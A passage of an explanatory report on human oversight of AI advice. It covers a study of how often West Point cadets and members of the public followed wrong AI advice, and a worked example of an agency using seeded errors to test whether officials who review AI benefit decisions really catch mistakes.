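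Kahn and colleagues focused on the easier images, where people had enough information to check the AI's advice. In trials with AI advice, whether right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

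Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public barely distinguished between the two.

The comparison of how often the two groups rejected good advice is doubtful. The rates were similar, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but only about half of the trials had correct advice, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected it roughly nine times out of ten. The count probably includes people who didn't change their answer because it was already right.

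West Point teaches cadets about AI and military decisions, and Kahn and colleagues think this may explain why they followed less bad advice. The study cannot show that, because every cadet had been through West Point and nobody had been randomly assigned to its training. The groups also differed in many other ways:

- The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become common.
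- Women made up 57% of the public group and 28% of the cadets.
- 36% of the public had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 59% of the cadets.
- In practice rounds, the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%.

The difference in practice scores is especially important because, with only two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for these scores, but five practice images are a rough measure of skill. West Point could test its training properly by randomly choosing half of a year group to take the AI course a term early, then comparing the two halves before the others take it.

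### Testing whether a review is real

An agency can use seeded errors to test its reviewers. Suppose it uses AI to decide benefit claims, and officials check every decision. Over several weeks, the agency gives them 1,000 cases, including 50 in which it has inserted errors. It records how many of the 50 errors they catch and how many of the other 950 decisions they change. The last column of the table assumes that the AI makes 2,000 wrong decisions a year and that officials catch real errors at the same rate as the inserted ones.

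| Inserted errors caught | Other decisions changed | What the result suggests | Wrong decisions left each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 (90%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | Officials can tell good decisions from bad ones | 200 |
| 20 of 50 (40%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | They are checking, but miss most errors | 1,200 |
| 5 of 50 (10%) | 95 of 950 (10%) | They do no better than changing decisions at random | 1,800 |

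The agency needs both counts, because officials who rejected every decision would catch all 50 errors. It should also have experts review the other decisions that officials changed, since some may have been real mistakes by the AI. With only 50 inserted errors, the result is approximate. If officials catch 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 28% to 54%.

The agency should choose a pass mark before the test, based on how much harm a missed error would do. If officials fail, the agency can give them more time or better information and test them again. If they still fail, the agency is in effect delegating the decisions to the AI. It should then either stop using the AI or tell the public this and justify the AI's use on accuracy alone.

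The test can overstate how well reviewers catch errors. If the agency decides 100,000 claims a year, errors make up at least 5% of the test cases but only 2% of ordinary ones, and Wolfe's experiments suggest that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than the AI's own, so the agency should copy mistakes the AI has made. It must also ensure that no inserted error affects a real person's payments.

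Seeded errors also work only where the agency knows the right answer. An official could catch all 50 errors and still approve every decision that follows an unfair rule, such as Jordan's practice of not counting foreign children in a family's size. Applicants therefore still need a way to challenge the rule itself.
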